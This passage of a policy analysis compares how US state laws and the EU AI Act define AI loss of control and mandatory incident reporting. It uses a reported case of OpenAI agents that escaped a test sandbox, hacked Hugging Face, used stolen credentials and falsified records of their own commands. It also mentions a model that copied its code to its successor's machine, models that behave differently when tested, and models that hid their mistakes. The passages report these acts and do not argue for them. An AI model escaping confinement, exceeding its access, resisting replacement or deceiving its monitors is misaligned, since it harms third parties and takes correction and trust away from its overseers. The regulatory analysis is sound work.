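| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Mostly none required | Not stated | Can be reversible | Usually | Designers or operators |
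| Playbook, Bounded or Strict (Stix and colleagues) | Above about $1.4 billion | Hard to interrupt | Difficult to impossible | No | Not stated |
| Control loop (Barrett and colleagues) | Any breach of a safety constraint | Any | Can be reversible | No | Whoever acts as controller |
| Time window (Carlucci and colleagues) | Serious harm in prospect | Too long to prevent the harm | People can't reverse or halt changes in time | No | The developer's staff |

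In the Playbook, Stix and colleagues don't count an event as loss of control if it does little damage. The state laws treat severity separately, since their trigger requires both a loss of control and an injury that it caused. This is better because it allows for a loss of control that harms nobody, even though the states don't require reports of one. Barrett and colleagues also attribute to Gomez (2025) the view that losing control of an AI system is itself a harm. A state that accepted this view would have no reason to wait for an injury before requiring a report.

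How much an agent can do without oversight depends on its speed as well as on the time available. Drawing on public materials, Carlucci and colleagues compare a 30-minute delay in monitoring with the pace at which agents act. An agent that takes one action every five seconds will have taken 360 actions before the monitor reacts, far more than a person at a keyboard would take in the same time. A fixed minimum duration in a statute would therefore become less suitable as models get faster.

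Reversibility can refer to control or to harm, and one can easily be reversible without the other. The coding agent's user regained control at once, but the deleted data did not come back. The Safety Reports focus on whether control can be regained, so they would not cover a permanent harm that an AI system does in a second and never repeats. Carlucci and colleagues include the ability to reverse what the AI has done, which fits better with what a victim cares about.

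If loss of control required a model to act against instructions, some real incidents would be hard to classify. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, an evaluation partner had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, so it is debatable which instructions they broke. The control-loop account avoids this question, because the models weren't supposed to touch outside systems and did, whatever anyone had told them. The account also covers cases where a criminal orders a model to break out of its developer's limits, even though the model is following its user's instructions.

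The question of whose control counts matters most when somebody steals a model. If the thief can direct the model, it is not "outside of anyone's control", so the theft would not count as loss of control under either Safety Report, though the developer would certainly call it that. SB 53 has a separate trigger for stolen model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, which suggests that legislators meant something else by "loss of control". The same question arises, less sharply, when developers publish models for anyone to download. The developer can't shut down other people's copies, but each user can shut down their own, so humans in general keep the ability that the EU code describes.

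### An escape of two hours

Suppose a developer is testing an agent that runs on a frontier model and has instructed it to stay inside its sandbox. The agent finds a way out and spends two hours reading public websites. It doesn't damage anything, hurt anyone or deceive anyone. A monitor then alerts an engineer, who shuts the agent down at the first attempt.

Under the three state laws, the developer has nothing to report. The agent has arguably evaded its developer's control, but the third trigger is not met without an injury, and no catastrophe has occurred. The developer might still want to mention the episode in its next assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

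The escape is clearly not a loss of control under the definitions in the Safety Reports, the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (which nearly repeats the 2025 Safety Report's wording), and the Gladstone plan, because the engineer regained control immediately and at little cost. The Playbook classes the escape as a Deviation. The escape falls below all three of Gruetzemacher's classes, which apply only where regaining control is extremely costly.

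The incident counts just as clearly as loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, because the agent disobeyed an instruction and operated beyond its intended scope. It also counts under the control-loop account if staying inside the sandbox was one of the safety constraints.

The answers under the remaining definitions depend on how the wording is read or on further facts. Nobody was directing the agent for two hours, but someone could have shut it down at any point, so the answer under the EU code depends on how its ambiguous "or" is read. Even on the broad reading, the event is probably too small to amount to a systemic risk. Under RAND's wording, the answer depends on whether the consequences were "potentially catastrophic", and so on what the agent could have done outside. Under Carlucci and colleagues' definition, it depends on whether the engineer could have acted in time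 to prevent serious harm. Nothing harmful happened, but that may be because the agent was only trying to read. If it could have done serious damage in the first ten minutes, a shutdown after two hours doesn't show that anyone was in control.

Changing one fact at a time shows which facts matter under each definition. If the engineer had tried to stop the agent after ten minutes and failed until the two hours were up, the incident would be closer to a loss of control under either reading of the EU code, but the state laws would still require nothing. If the engineer's first attempt had worked as before, but the agent had meanwhile crashed a hospital's booking system and a patient had been injured as a result, the states would probably require a report, even though the developer had no more or less control over the agent than in the original example.

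### A scale in place of a single line

Because there is so little agreement about where loss of control begins, a graded scale is an attractive alternative to a single threshold. A law must still define when a company has to file a report, but grades can set a longer deadline and a shorter form for minor cases. They could also make reporting easier, because a company that resists saying it lost control of its agents may be more willing to report an incident at the lowest of four levels.

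The Playbook's scale would be of little use in an incident law. Nobody has reported damage near $1.4 billion from the breach of Hugging Face, so on the public facts it is a Deviation, the same grade as the unwanted purchase. Stix and colleagues wanted to draw attention to the gravest threats, so it makes sense that they put everything smaller in one grade. An incident law has to sort the events that are happening now, so most of its grades need to cover smaller events.

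One way to grade incidents of lost control would be by what it took to regain control. In the mildest cases, an ordinary stop command works. In the next grade, the developer has to cut off network access or cancel passwords, and in the grade above that, it needs help from other companies or the authorities. Staff will usually know within days which of these happened, whereas estimates of economic damage can take months. Harm would still need a separate test, because an agent can do a great deal of damage before obeying the first command to stop.

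A four-level scale has three boundaries to dispute, while a yes-or-no test has one, and the company that assigns the level has a reason to choose a low level. If only the upper levels were reportable, a company could still avoid reporting an incident by grading it low. A graded scale would probably serve the law better than the present test, but only if the lowest level also carried some duty to tell the regulator.

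### What a regulator would have to measure

Either kind of test would need facts that SB 53's short report form doesn't specifically require. The most basic is a timeline of when the AI system first went outside its limits, when a monitor first detected this, when a person understood what was happening, when that person ordered a stop, and when the last copy stopped. The gaps between these times show where the control loop failed.

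The regulator would also need to know how many copies were running, whether the stop reached all of them, what access and permissions they had, and who at the company had the authority to intervene. It would need a record of the agents' constraints written before the incident. Otherwise, a developer could claim afterwards that its agents had never been barred from using the internet.

"Reliably" is the hardest word in the EU definition to measure, because one successful shutdown doesn't show that the next will work. Developers could test a stop procedure with drills, but even if it works in 20 out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure. Running that many is feasible for an automatic cutoff, but less so for a procedure that involves waking an executive at night.

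The arithmetic also holds only if a model behaves in a drill as it would in a real emergency. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognize when they are being tested and in some experiments behave differently as a result. A long record of successful drills is therefore better evidence about the staff and the equipment than about a model that might resist. They also report that nobody yet knows how capable a model must be before it is likely enough to undermine control that a law should require precautions. A regulator can measure how long a shutdown took without knowing this, so shutdown time is a sensible place to start.

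## The four reportable incidents in US state law

A developer that has recorded all of these times must still decide whether the law requires a report. In California, New York and Illinois, that depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which California wrote and the other two states copied.

### The definition as a decision procedure

SB 53's codified text on Counsel Stack lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and any one is enough. A developer could apply the definition by asking these questions in order:

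1. Does the event concern one of the developer's own frontier models? If not, the developer has no duty to report.
2. Did anyone gain unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modify them or copy them out, and did death or bodily injury result?
3. Did harm result from the materialization of a catastrophic risk?
4. Did a loss of control of the model cause death or bodily injury?
5. Did the model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased, and not during a test meant to provoke such deception?

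Questions 2 to 5 are the weights, catastrophe, loss-of-control and deception triggers. The developer must report if the answer to any of them is yes, and otherwise does not have to.

The four triggers require different amounts of harm. The catastrophe trigger depends on a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, the weights and loss-of-control triggers require a single injury, and the deception trigger requires no injury. A developer would have to report an out-of-control agent that switched off a warehouse's lights if one worker tripped and broke a finger, but probably not one that stole $100 million without hurting anyone or deceiving the developer.

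Lawmakers seem to have known that no incident up to then would have met the law's reporting thresholds. According to Mission Local, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing on the breach of Hugging Face that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met those thresholds when the law passed.

### The breach under the triggers that require harm

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the definition to the breach soon after OpenAI disclosed it. The paper describes both models involved as frontier models, which is a condition for mandatory reporting. If either had used less computing power than the legal threshold, OpenAI would have had no duty to report that model's part in the attack, though California encourages such reports.

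Arnold and Llerena then rule out the weights, catastrophe and loss-of-control triggers because all three require actual harm. This is hard to dispute for weights and loss of control, since nobody has reported an injury. Hugging Face stores many models, but even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights, that alone would not meet the weights trigger.

Whether the catastrophe trigger applies is a little more debatable, because on the looser reading of "materialization" any harm that follows the dangerous event is reportable. The breach was a cyberattack that a frontier model carried out without human oversight, which is one of the listed kinds of conduct. Many developers download models from Hugging Face, so one could argue that the attack carried a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, for example if the agents had tampered with popular models. On that argument, OpenAI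 would have had to report the much smaller harm that did occur.

Arnold and Llerena don't consider this argument, and it probably goes too far. It would extend a trigger about catastrophes to attacks that only could have become catastrophes, and the legislators who wrote injury into the neighboring triggers are unlikely to have wanted that. The breach is therefore reportable only if it qualifies as deception.

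### The deception trigger, element by element

SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques". Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used them, since the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and then tried to complete its test with stolen information. But they also saw a more innocent interpretation, that the agents used every available means of solving the task. In July, no public information showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

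In August, the investigation by METR and Redwood Research supplied some of the missing evidence, including the agents' messages to one another, which Mission Local calls "secret", and the false records that some agents left of their own commands. The messages are fairly weak evidence of deception, because agents can communicate without permission and without misleading anyone. The false records are much stronger evidence, because they would have misled anyone who relied on them. The falsification was always small in scale, but the statute sets no minimum amount of deception.

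The deception must also be "against the frontier developer". The agents deceived Hugging Face and other services when they used other people's credentials to get into accounts, so this conduct doesn't count toward the trigger, even though it did more damage than the false records.

The model must use deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The agents escaped the sandbox, an important control, by exploiting a software flaw, which is closer to breaking in than to deception. They also tried to fool a check on how they had obtained the flags, but OpenAI had never implemented that check. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that there was therefore no control to subvert.

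However, the statute covers a model that uses deception "to subvert" controls, which suggests that an attempt is enough. If only successful deception counted, developers would have to report only the cases they are least likely to know about. The false command records fit this element better than the attempts to fool the scorer, if OpenAI's staff or automated monitors relied on those records.

The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Mission Local read SB 53 as exempting evaluations in general, but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not to make models deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena also conclude that this element is arguably met because, as far as they knew, OpenAI had not designed the test to produce a surprise attack on a real company.

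The exclusion itself is sensible. Researchers sometimes tempt a model to deceive them to find out whether it will. The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions an experiment in which a model due to be replaced inserted its own code into the computer intended for its successor. If developers had to report every such result, they would have a reason to stop running these tests.

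The exclusion is less clear when a test has more than one purpose. If OpenAI had deliberately kept the unsolvable tasks in ExploitGym to see whether agents would cheat and hide it, the exclusion might have applied to the false records. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. But the answer depends on the developer's intent, and the developer has the documents that would show it. A cautious legal department could have staff describe every difficult test as partly a test of deception.

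Arnold and Llerena think the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking can make an agent's actions more serious, but so can most improvements in capability. They consider the breach quite remote from the mass casualties and enormous damage the statute describes, because it caused limited financial harm and no injury.

There is a reasonable case on the other side. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and arguably evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. They continued for days, so a more destructive attack might have gone unnoticed for as long. OpenAI then quarantined a model and delayed its main training runs, which suggests that it thought the danger was greater than it had assumed.

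The statute's wording makes that case harder to win. The model must use deception "in a manner that demonstrates" increased risk, so the deception itself has to show the increase. The hacking and the cooperation among hundreds of agents were mostly what alarmed people about the breach, and false records on a small scale add only a little to that.

OpenAI might also argue that the breach revealed a risk without increasing it, because the agents could already hack before the test began. If that argument were accepted, almost no deception would qualify, because an incident nearly always reveals an ability the model already had.

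### Three conflicting answers

Based on the evidence now public, the breach probably satisfies the elements on deception, subversion and evaluation, but it may or may not satisfy the element on increased risk. Arnold and Llerena's answer in July, "unclear", is still the most accurate. The text of the law contradicts the claim that it exempts evaluations in general.

The emergency office's answer, that the breach "did not meet the threshold", is defensible only if the office found that the deception didn't show enough increase in risk. Jonathan Snow's quoted remark gives no reason. He testified on August 10, and OpenAI's technical report and the independent investigators' findings came out later that month. Unless OpenAI had privately told the office about the falsified records, the office reached its conclusion without the best evidence on deception. Its later statement to Mission Local doesn't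 address this evidence.

The office could have said that the breach did not qualify on the facts it had so far. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report it has filed, but it has no procedure for reopening a decision that no report was due.

### How the amendments of 2025 narrowed the definition

The definition was broader for most of the bill's time in the legislature. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, sets out the earlier version, which would probably have covered the breach.

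| Trigger | July 2025 draft | Final law | The breach under the draft | The breach under the final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or copying | Only if death or bodily injury results | Unclear | Not met |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a materialized catastrophic risk | Same wording, but a different definition of catastrophic risk | Probably not met | Probably not met |
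| Loss of control | Causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Causes death or bodily injury | Probably met, if OpenAI lost control | Not met |
| Deception | No need to show increased risk | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably met | Unclear |

The agents' theft of private code from Hugging Face would probably have counted as damage to property rights under the draft's loss-of-control trigger. People could still have disputed whether OpenAI had lost control, and an official would have had to decide what "loss of control" meant.

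The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis lists the change among amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. It describes the amendment as limiting certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This is strictly true only of the weights trigger. The loss-of-control trigger already required harm, and the amendment removed one type of harm from it. The deception trigger still requires no harm, but the amendment added the element that now makes the breach so hard to classify.

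According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the weights trigger changed on September 5, about a week before the final votes. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that a theft matters even before anyone is hurt, because a thief who fully controls the weights can train away the model's refusals of dangerous requests. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called the copying of weights "a huge, huge red flag".

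Suppose a criminal group steals a model's weights in March, removes the safeguards by May and uses the model in September to help with an attack that injures three people. Under the July draft, the developer would have had to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it. Under the final law, it has to report only after the attack, and only if someone traces the attack to the stolen copy, so the report comes too late to help prevent the attack.

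Senator Wiener told a committee that the floor amendments followed intensive work with stakeholders and the governor's administration, according to a transcript on CalMatters. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had made particular changes and why, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions". One possible reason for the new element in the deception trigger is that models fairly often mislead their developers in small ways. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, models wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes. Under the July wording, OpenAI might have had to report many such cases.

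No comparable reason is apparent for the weights trigger. Thefts of frontier models' weights are presumably rare, and a developer that discovers one can probably tell that it is serious without much analysis.

The amendment also weakened the 24-hour rule. A developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. When the committee proposed this rule in July, a theft of weights was a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. Now, outside the deception trigger, an event generally counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody has been harmed. The rule therefore mostly covers incidents that have already hurt someone and may hurt others.

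The committee seems to have missed this effect. In its September analysis, it wrote that developers would have to report some events to law enforcement immediately, such as the discovery that a model "helped develop a bioweapon." On the ordinary reading of the final text, a bioweapon that nobody has released has caused no harm, so SB 53 wouldn't require a developer to report the discovery to the police, though any sensible company would.

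### Conclusions before evidence

Arnold and Llerena object to the deception trigger itself, as well as to the outcome for Hugging Face. A developer cannot tell whether the trigger requires a report until it has investigated and learned that its model deceived it, for what purpose, and what this implies about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are supposed to produce such information, so it makes little sense to require that information before anyone has to file one.

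METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for the use of a model, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The investigation didn't settle whether the breach demonstrated an increase in catastrophic risk.

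The number of elements further reduces the chance of a report, because a developer must find all of them before it has to report. Suppose a company's lawyers think each of the four elements is 80% likely to be met, and that the elements are independent. The chance that all four are met is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the lawyers could truthfully advise that the incident probably isn't reportable, even though they think each element is probably met. For the overall chance to pass 50%, they would need to be about 84% confident of each. In practice the elements are likely to be correlated to some extent, so the effect would be smaller, but it would always make reporting less likely.

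The trigger also gives a company a reason not to look for deception. If nobody had read the transcripts, OpenAI could have truthfully said that it had discovered none.

The filter has a legitimate purpose, since an office that received a report on every misleading line a model wrote would soon stop reading the reports. But developers and officials can apply some filters on the first day and others only after months of work. They can usually tell on the first day whether a model got into another company's computers. OpenAI knew this had happened by July 20, when it connected its agents to the intrusion, and this was what Hugging Face and everyone else most needed to know.

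### Whether New York and Illinois use the same words

The same tests would apply to the breach of Hugging Face in California, New York and Illinois, although published summaries give different impressions of how closely the state laws match. The New York State Legislature's text of the bill that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law, word for word apart from punctuation and numbering. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of SB 315, the version that one chamber passes on to the other, also uses the same definition.

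Some of the confusion comes from old drafts. San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that New York would require reports even when serious harm was only possible. That was correct for the version of the RAISE Act the legislature had passed, which covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Under that text, which the 2026 law repealed, a model's escape or theft could have qualified without any injury or deception.

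Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary of SB 53, refers to loss of control of a "foundation model". The July draft used that term, but the enacted law uses "frontier model". A foundation model can be any size, so a reader of the summary might think that incidents with much smaller models are reportable.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reproduces New York's definition accurately, but it describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. The statute covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It would therefore cover an unreleased model running on a server in Albany, but not a similar model that a company developed and tested entirely in Texas. Because the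 breach began with internal tests, this part of the law's scope matters most for similar incidents.

New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. Unlike California, it gives its regulator, the Department of Financial Services, broad power to make rules. The department could perhaps define "deceptive techniques", or specify how much more risk counts as "materially" more, without new legislation.

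### Deadlines

The three states share a definition but not a timetable. California's reporting rules, which Counsel Stack also reproduces, are the slowest.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Has facts that support a reasonable belief |
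| Imminent risk to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Recipient of the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| First annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

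Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes California's law as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. The statute uses the word "discovering", which doesn't quite demand certainty, but a company could easily read it that way. New York and Illinois use a lower standard, which partly answers Arnold and Llerena's objection. A developer that has seen falsified records but isn't sure what they mean may have enough for a reasonable belief. The lower standard doesn't help if nobody at the company has looked at the records.

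If the clock had started on July 20, neither deadline would have forced OpenAI to disclose the incident sooner. The 72 hours would have ended on July 23 and the 15 days on August 4, and OpenAI told the public on July 21. If the clock had started with the staff alert of June 27, the 72 hours would have ended on June 30, well before the main attack, and the 15 days on July 12, during it. But what staff knew in June fell far short of the states' current definition of a critical safety incident, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference under that definition.

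### What a report contains and who sees it

New York requires the same four items as California: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The Illinois text requires the state to include internal use in the form it creates, but does not list it among the items a developer must disclose.

Arnold and Llerena compare this with the questions outsiders had about the breach: how well OpenAI had secured the sandbox, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how long detection took, whether there had been earlier warnings and whether any of the harm was continuing. A developer could complete California's form without answering any of them.

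The requirement to give reasons also works poorly for doubtful cases. A company that isn't sure whether an incident qualifies has to explain why it does, and there is no obvious place to report something as a precaution. Its lawyers will also think about who might read the explanation. In Illinois, the report goes straight to the attorney general, who enforces the law. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, and California's may pass them to other state agencies. California's attorney general responded to the attack by announcing an investigation, according to Mission Local, so few companies will want to admit in writing that their model deceived them and increased the risk of a catastrophe.

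The public will see much less, because all three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. California's emergency office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymized and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because San Francisco Public Press counted five companies subject to SB 53 when the law passed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. If one of them reports a single serious incident in a year, the office may have to choose between a summary that identifies the company and one that is too vague to be useful.

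Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so reporting doesn't depend only on the developer's judgment. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal where they can do this confidentially. Someone at Hugging Face could have used it in July. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

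### Penalties

SB 53's drafters cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million in the same round of amendments that narrowed the triggers. New York also cut its maximum for repeat violations by 90%, from $30 million in the original RAISE Act to $3 million. A large frontier developer has, by definition, more than $500 million in annual revenue, so California's $1 million maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

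SB 53's $1 million penalty is for violating the law, for example by failing to report an incident. Other laws determine what a company owes for the disaster itself, so San Francisco Public Press's figure of $20,000 per life for a disaster with 50 victims doesn't reflect the company's full liability. A $1 million fine for failing to report is not trivial. The larger problem is that the state would have to prove that the incident was reportable. In a deception case, it would need evidence on every element, most of it from the company's own files.

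In New York and Illinois, the penalty for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must still file reports, but neither state's penalty section sets a fine for failing to do so.

It is hard to tell how well the system is working in California, the only state where it is in force. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The emergency office's first annual summary, due from January 2027, may give some idea. But the summary only has to cover critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, so it could leave out the breach of Hugging Face.

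## The European Union's serious incident test

OpenAI reported the breach of Hugging Face to the European Commission. The Commission's digital policy spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on July 23 that it had received the notification, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Lawyers disagree about whether European law required OpenAI to report the breach.

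### Four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, counts as serious if it causes any of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

1. A person's death, or serious harm to a person's health.
2. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
3. A breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights.
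4. Serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to meet the European Union's test for a serious incident, and so is one ruined building if the harm is "serious". The harm has to happen, so an agent that comes close to shutting down a power station and then stops has not caused a serious incident.

The Act doesn't define "serious" or several of the other terms. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad criticism from industry, because companies were trying to build reporting procedures around terms whose meaning they had to guess. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that a company has to decide that an incident is serious before the reporting process begins, and that it is unclear how different companies could make that decision consistently.

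### Which models the duty covers

Two reporting duties in the Act share this definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or health care, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

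The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The impact must result from the models' reach or from their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes loss of control and cyber offence among its examples of what providers have to address.

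A company must report serious incidents if its model poses systemic risk, but an incident counts as serious only if it leads to one of the four harms. If such a model gives wrong medical advice and one patient dies, the death may be reportable even though a single death is hardly systemic. The AI Office might learn a good deal about systemic risk from a model's escape from a sandbox, but the escape isn't a serious incident under Article 3(49) unless it leads to one of the four harms.

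The drafting is also a problem, because the definition refers to an AI *system* while Article 55 regulates *models*. OpenAI's agents were probably systems, because each one combined a model with tools. In other cases, a company could argue that its model was not a system and so fell outside the definition, but that reading would leave Article 55(1)(c) with almost nothing to apply to.

### The Code of Practice and the reporting template

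Article 55 doesn't specify how long "undue delay" is. The safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, which also contains the EU's definition of loss of control, sets specific deadlines for a first report from companies that sign it. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and they are similar to those Article 73 sets for high-risk systems.

| What happened | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (the code) |
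|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

A signatory then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that. It must describe the chain of events, analyze the root cause, and include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. California requires none of this. Near misses are reported only as part of a report on a serious incident, so a company that had only near misses would have nothing to file.

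The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models. According to act legal, the template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make doubtful cases somewhat easier to report than in California, where the company has to state why the event qualifies.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the code's signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has the duty in Article 55 but has not accepted the code's timetable.

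The voluntary code sets a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but the statute has no such category. The Commission's non-binding guidance counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A stricter reader could argue that the deadline applies only when a breach also causes one of the statute's four harms, because a voluntary code can't add a fifth.

### The draft guidance of September 2025

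The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the most detailed official reading of Article 3(49). It covers only high-risk systems, and its fourth paragraph expressly excludes general-purpose models. It is still useful for a case like OpenAI's because the reporting duties for both use the same definition, and no equally detailed document exists for the duty on general-purpose models.

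The Commission reads "incident or malfunctioning" broadly. Temporary downtime can qualify, and so can "unexpected system behaviour", which would easily cover agents that leave their sandbox. In practice, whether an event counts as a serious incident therefore depends almost entirely on the harm that results.

Under the draft, an incident causes harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. One example is a system that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor who relies on the reading to harm a patient. Taken literally, the test is very broad. If a travel assistant books the wrong train and the train derails, the passenger would not have been hurt without the booking mistake. The Commission narrows the test by requiring that people were using the system for its intended purpose or misusing it in a foreseeable way, but this does not exclude the train case.

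Serious harm to health includes anything that puts a person in hospital, as well as temporary impairment of a body function. A disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, it destroys essential records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. A company that doesn't yet know whether the damage is permanent should still file an initial report within the two-day deadline. This sensibly addresses a problem that California leaves open, where a company may still be waiting for facts when the deadline arrives.

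The Commission interprets the fundamental rights provision more narrowly than its text. Article 3(49) covers any breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights and, for this harm alone, omits the word "serious". The Commission would require reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. This threshold may be good policy, but someone reading only the statute would not expect it.

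Whether property damage is serious depends mainly on whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose. The cost of the damage is "not decisive" but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. That threshold is €25 for a €500 laptop and €50 million for a €1 billion dam, so a wrecked laptop might count while €40 million of damage to the dam would not. A footnote softens this by including scale and monetary value in the general assessment of seriousness. The 5% figure also doesn't help with stolen software that the owner wrote, because it has no purchase price.

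*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes one system and one occurrence. The paper cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose without anyone arranging it. Asking what would have happened without one particular algorithm is of little use in that case.

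The Commission took comments on the draft until November 7, 2025, and does not appear to have adopted a final version. The final version is somewhat less urgent now because the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the rules for systems built into regulated products moved to August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

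### The breach of Hugging Face under the European test

On the wording of Article 3(49) alone, the breach was probably not a serious incident. Nobody died or was hurt. Hugging Face is important to AI developers but is probably not critical infrastructure, and the disruption was not irreversible.

The fundamental rights category is less clear-cut, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The breach might qualify if the agents reached personal data on a large scale, but the public evidence about Hugging Face doesn't show that they did. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into foreign government databases holding health information. If any of those databases are European, the allegation could matter more under the AI Act than under California's own reporting law.

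The incident comes closest to meeting the test through harm to property. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents took full control of at least one of Hugging Face's servers. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert in June. Article 3(49) doesn't specify whose property must be harmed, so harm to OpenAI's own systems could also count.

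Suppose a compromised server cost €10,000. Its owner can't safely use it until someone rebuilds it, and a day or two of an engineer's time would cost more than the 5% floor of €500. The breach could meet the definition this way, but a server that works again by the end of the week is a weak example of serious harm to property, and the damage to it has little to do with why the breach alarmed people.

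The incident qualifies much more easily under the Commission's wider view, because it was plainly a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20, so the code's five-day reporting period would have ended on July 25. The Commission had received the notification by July 23.

Published opinions differ on whether the Act required OpenAI to report the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the report was required. Only the statute is binding, and a court could reject the Commission's reading of it. But OpenAI had signed the code, which commits it to reporting serious cyberattacks within five days, and it would have little credibility arguing that this wasn't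 one.

### Whether the Act applies during testing

A more basic objection is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the exemption doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions, but that specialists still think the Act doesn't apply to these incidents.

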